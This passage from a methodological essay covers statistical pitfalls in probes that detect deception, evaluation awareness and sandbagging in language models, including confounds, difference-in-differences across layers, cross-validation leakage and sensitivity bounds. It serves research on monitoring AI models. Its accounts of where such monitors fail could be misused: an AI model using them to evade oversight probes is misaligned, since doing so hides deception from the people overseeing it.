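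Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, while language was one of the strongest. This largely held in a 27-billion-parameter model, although harmfulness compared better with the other features there. Halving the effect of a strong confound by subtraction may therefore still leave that effect stronger than deception's. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to look for barely changed the probes. An AI system carried out most of this work, and the researcher gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

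Crossing the training data as well can prevent the problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes meant to detect whether a prompt is part of an evaluation. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

| Test prompts | Trained on two opposite corners | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
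| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe in the middle column detected format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark format, had almost no effect on it.

The success in the last column is less certain than it looks. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. A probe could therefore have learned to recognize ShareGPT's content in either format. The conversational evaluation prompts were only the opening lines of dialogues from a test dataset, and they may not look like evaluations to anyone. A crossed grid rules out only the confound that forms its second dimension, so the rest of the text has to be comparable across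 all four groups.

### Regressing confounds out of the activations

When a developer can measure a confound but can't balance it, they can use regression as another test. They predict each activation from features such as length and punctuation, using only the training data, then train a new probe on the residuals. A large drop in performance suggests that the original probe relied on those features. If performance stays high, the probe may still be reading unmeasured features or nonlinear effects of the measured ones.

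Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this idea to probes that predict how badly a model will do on the next token. The controls were the model's output confidence (the probability it gives its most likely token) and the length of the activation. Carmichael ranked all the variables, removed the part of the probe's score and of the model's error that the controls could predict, and correlated the remainders. Controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation across 14 models, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. On GPT-2 the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and adding output entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability) as a control reduced it to 0.211. Probes with random directions or shuffled labels scored near zero.

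That 60.3% may include real information about difficulty. The model computes its confidence from the same activations the probe reads, so a real internal sign of difficulty may also lower confidence, and the regression then removes it. Roth and colleagues warn about such "bad controls", which are control variables that the treatment itself affects. Carmichael's figure still shows how much of the probe's information a developer could get more easily from the output. Such a figure is less useful for a deception probe, because if lying makes a model less confident, controlling for confidence removes part of the effect of lying.

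Sahoo and colleagues' study is an extreme case of over-adjustment. They regressed out dataset identity, the number of answer options and response length, and accuracy at classifying three kinds of reasoning fell from 100% to about 33.5%, which is chance. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation. But each dataset had exactly one label, so removing each dataset's average activation also removed each label's average. When all classes have the same average, logistic regression does best by setting every weight to zero, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Their design can't separate format from reasoning, with or without the adjustment.

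Low power also complicates the contrast in *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, where adjusting for six prompt features removed every significant site on MMLU-Pro but not on MMLU. This difference is weak evidence that prompt features explain the results on MMLU-Pro but not on MMLU, because the MMLU-Pro test had only five subjects in each group. Its smallest possible p-value was 0.008, compared with 0.00016 for MMLU, which had eight subjects in each group. After the study's correction for testing many sites, even at the 5% level, either at least 16% of a model's MMLU-Pro sites are significant or none are. A modest weakening of the signal could therefore eliminate all of them at once.

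The study's calibration test planted differences along ten random directions, and the adjusted probe detected only five of them, even at four standard deviations. The adjustment, which used 64 components of the prompt's wording, also left much of the confound in place. A classifier could still identify which of the 16 subjects a question came from, with an average score of 0.765 to 0.961, compared with 0.0625 for guessing.

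Comparing the activation probe with a text-only probe, as Schwarz did, avoids altering the activations. On MMLU, the activation probes scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was not significant in any model. This comparison requires both probes to have the same number of features. In Braun's simulations, increasing the number of control features from 96 to 1,200 raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 99%, because a control probe with more features learned less from the same data and was easier to beat.

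### Controls that disappear when differenced

Combining subtraction with regression creates a further problem. Caetano and Callaway (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates*, point out that the usual regression removes each unit's fixed effect by differencing every variable, including the controls. A researcher who controls for a state's population then compares states with similar population growth, even if their sizes differ. Characteristics that never change, such as region, drop out of the regression. Caetano and Callaway call the resulting error hidden linearity bias.

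Prompt length has the same problem when the two measurements are layers. Let $X_p$ be the length of prompt $p$ and $\beta_k$ its effect on the score at layer $k$. The difference in scores is

$$s_{p2} - s_{p1} = (m_2 - m_1) + c D_p + (\beta_2 - \beta_1) X_p + (e_{p2} - e_{p1}).$$

A prompt has the same length at both layers, so the change in length is always zero and controlling for it has no effect. Suppose deceptive prompts are 200 tokens longer, and each 100 tokens add 0.5 to the early score and 0.8 to the late one. Length then adds 0.6 to the apparent effect of deception on the differenced score, even with this control in the regression.

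When a probe's readings are differenced between two moments in a conversation, the change in length can still serve as a control, but it can mislead. A conversation that grows from 500 to 600 tokens changes in length by the same amount as one that grows from 5,000 to 5,100, but a probe may respond to the two quite differently.

Caetano and Callaway's solution is to difference the outcome but keep the controls at their original values. For a probe, this means regressing the differenced activations on length itself. With ordinary linear regression, regressing length out at each layer separately and then subtracting gives the same result, because each layer gets its own coefficient.

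They also offer a diagnostic that doesn't require the outcome. A regression implicitly gives each unit a weight, so a researcher can apply those weights and check whether the groups have similar values of the control variables. In data on stand-your-ground laws, which expand the right to use force in self-defense, the usual regression balanced changes in population and income between states, but it often did little to balance their levels and sometimes made the balance worse. A probe researcher could check prompt length, topic and format in the same way, though balance on these features wouldn't show that unmeasured features are balanced.

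### Keeping pairs together in validation

Cross-validation trains a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest, in rotation. Both members of a pair have to stay on the same side of each split, or the test data isn't independent of the training data.

Differenced data can leak severely between the training and test sets. Researchers often use each pair twice, once as $d$ with the label "true minus false" and once as $-d$ with the opposite label. A linear probe without an intercept that classifies $d$ correctly also classifies $-d$ correctly. Suppose the labels are random and the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, so the probe can fit the training data perfectly. With a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test differences have their negation in the training data. The probe classifies all of those and about half of the others correctly, so its accuracy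 is about 90% even though the labels are random.

Larger groups can leak as well. The knowledge-and-reasoning study divided 16 exam subjects into two groups alphabetically, a split that shouldn't correspond to anything in the model. A probe trained on questions from every subject scored 0.802, which appeared overwhelmingly significant. With whole subjects held out, the score was 0.574 and no longer significant. A deception study should likewise hold out entire scenarios and instruction wordings, not just pairs. Even then, the test can't reveal a cue that all the scenarios share.

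### Comparing changes in AUROC

A developer can also apply difference-in-differences to evaluation results. The developer measures the AUROC of a raw probe and a differenced probe on two datasets, one where the confound predicts the label and one where it doesn't. If subtraction has worked, AUROC should fall less from the first dataset to the second for the differenced probe than for the raw one.

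A 2026 experiment on token averaging used this kind of comparison. Earlier tests had found that probes trained on role-play scored sandbagging responses below honest ones, and the researcher wanted to know whether the format of the responses mattered. The experiment replaced 912 responses with a fixed sentence that stated the same answer. It compared a probe that averages activations over the whole response with a separately trained probe that averages only the last four tokens. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.2 3B:

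| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the changes is 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. To compute the interval, the researcher drew random samples of the responses and used the same sample in all four cells to preserve the pairing. The interval doesn't include variation from retraining the probes.

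The effect of the fixed sentence depends on which tokens the probe averages. But the sentence also removed the model's reasoning, which was the basis for labeling a response as deceptive, so the comparison can't show that format caused the reversed ranking. The probes might also have used the question's source dataset as a cue, since a score based only on that reached 0.946.

AUROC has a maximum of 1, so the choice of scale can decide the result, as it can for probe scores. Suppose a raw probe falls from 0.99 to 0.90 when the confound stops predicting the label, and a differenced probe falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The differenced probe lost 0.15 and the raw probe 0.09, so the differenced probe seems to depend more on the confound. But with normally distributed scores, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ is proportional to the standardized gap between the class means. On that scale the raw probe lost 1.04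 and the differenced probe 0.46, so the raw probe seems to depend more on it. The token-averaging result doesn't depend on the scale, because one AUROC rose and the other fell, and this remains true under any increasing transformation.

### How large a violation would explain the result

If these tests show that parallel trends doesn't hold exactly, a developer can still assume that the later violation is at most $M$ times the largest earlier one, as in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023). The breakdown value is the smallest $M$ at which the effect could be zero.

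Their software package, *HonestDiD*, includes an example on Medicaid expansion. If the violation in the first year of the expansion was no larger than the worst violation between earlier years, the expansion raised insurance coverage among low-income childless adults by 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If the violation could be up to twice as large, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the breakdown value is about 2. These intervals account for sampling error in both the effect and the earlier violations.

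For a probe, the breakdown value is the difference-in-differences divided by the largest change in the gap between neighboring early layers, or 2/0.5 = 4 in the earlier worked example. But this assumes the two layers are adjacent. If they are ten layers apart, each step can add a violation, and the breakdown value falls to $2/(10 \times 0.5) = 0.4$. A topic gap that changed less than half as fast as it did in its fastest early step could then explain the entire effect. Measuring the earlier violations over equally long stretches of layers would make the comparison fairer, if there are enough early layers.

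*HonestDiD* can also limit how sharply the trend bends, which suits a topic gap that grows steadily. If the gap grows by 0.2 units per layer in the early layers, a straight line predicts 2 more units after ten layers, so a 2-unit increase would give no evidence of deception. This restriction is doubtful across the middle of a network, where Csordás and colleagues found an abrupt change in what layers do.

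Researchers can also use comparisons other than early layers, since Roth and colleagues note that the bounds work with any placebo estimate, provided the researcher is willing to assume how it relates to the bias. Suppose two groups of honest prompts, with the same difference in topic as the main groups, move apart by 0.8 units over the same later layers. The bias would have to be 2.5 times as large as that placebo difference to explain an effect of 2 units. Whether that is plausible depends on how else the deceptive prompts differ. If they also contain an instruction to lie, comparing the honest groups can't measure the effect of its wording.

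Roth and colleagues also describe using two comparison groups whose trends should lie on either side of the trend the treated group would have had without treatment. A developer could choose one set of honest prompts on a topic whose signal grows quickly through the layers and another on a topic whose signal grows slowly. If scores rise by 2.5 and 1 on these sets and by 3 on the deceptive prompts, the effect of deception lies between 0.5 and 2. The developer still has to argue that scores on the deceptive prompts' topics would have risen by between 1 and 2.5 without deception.
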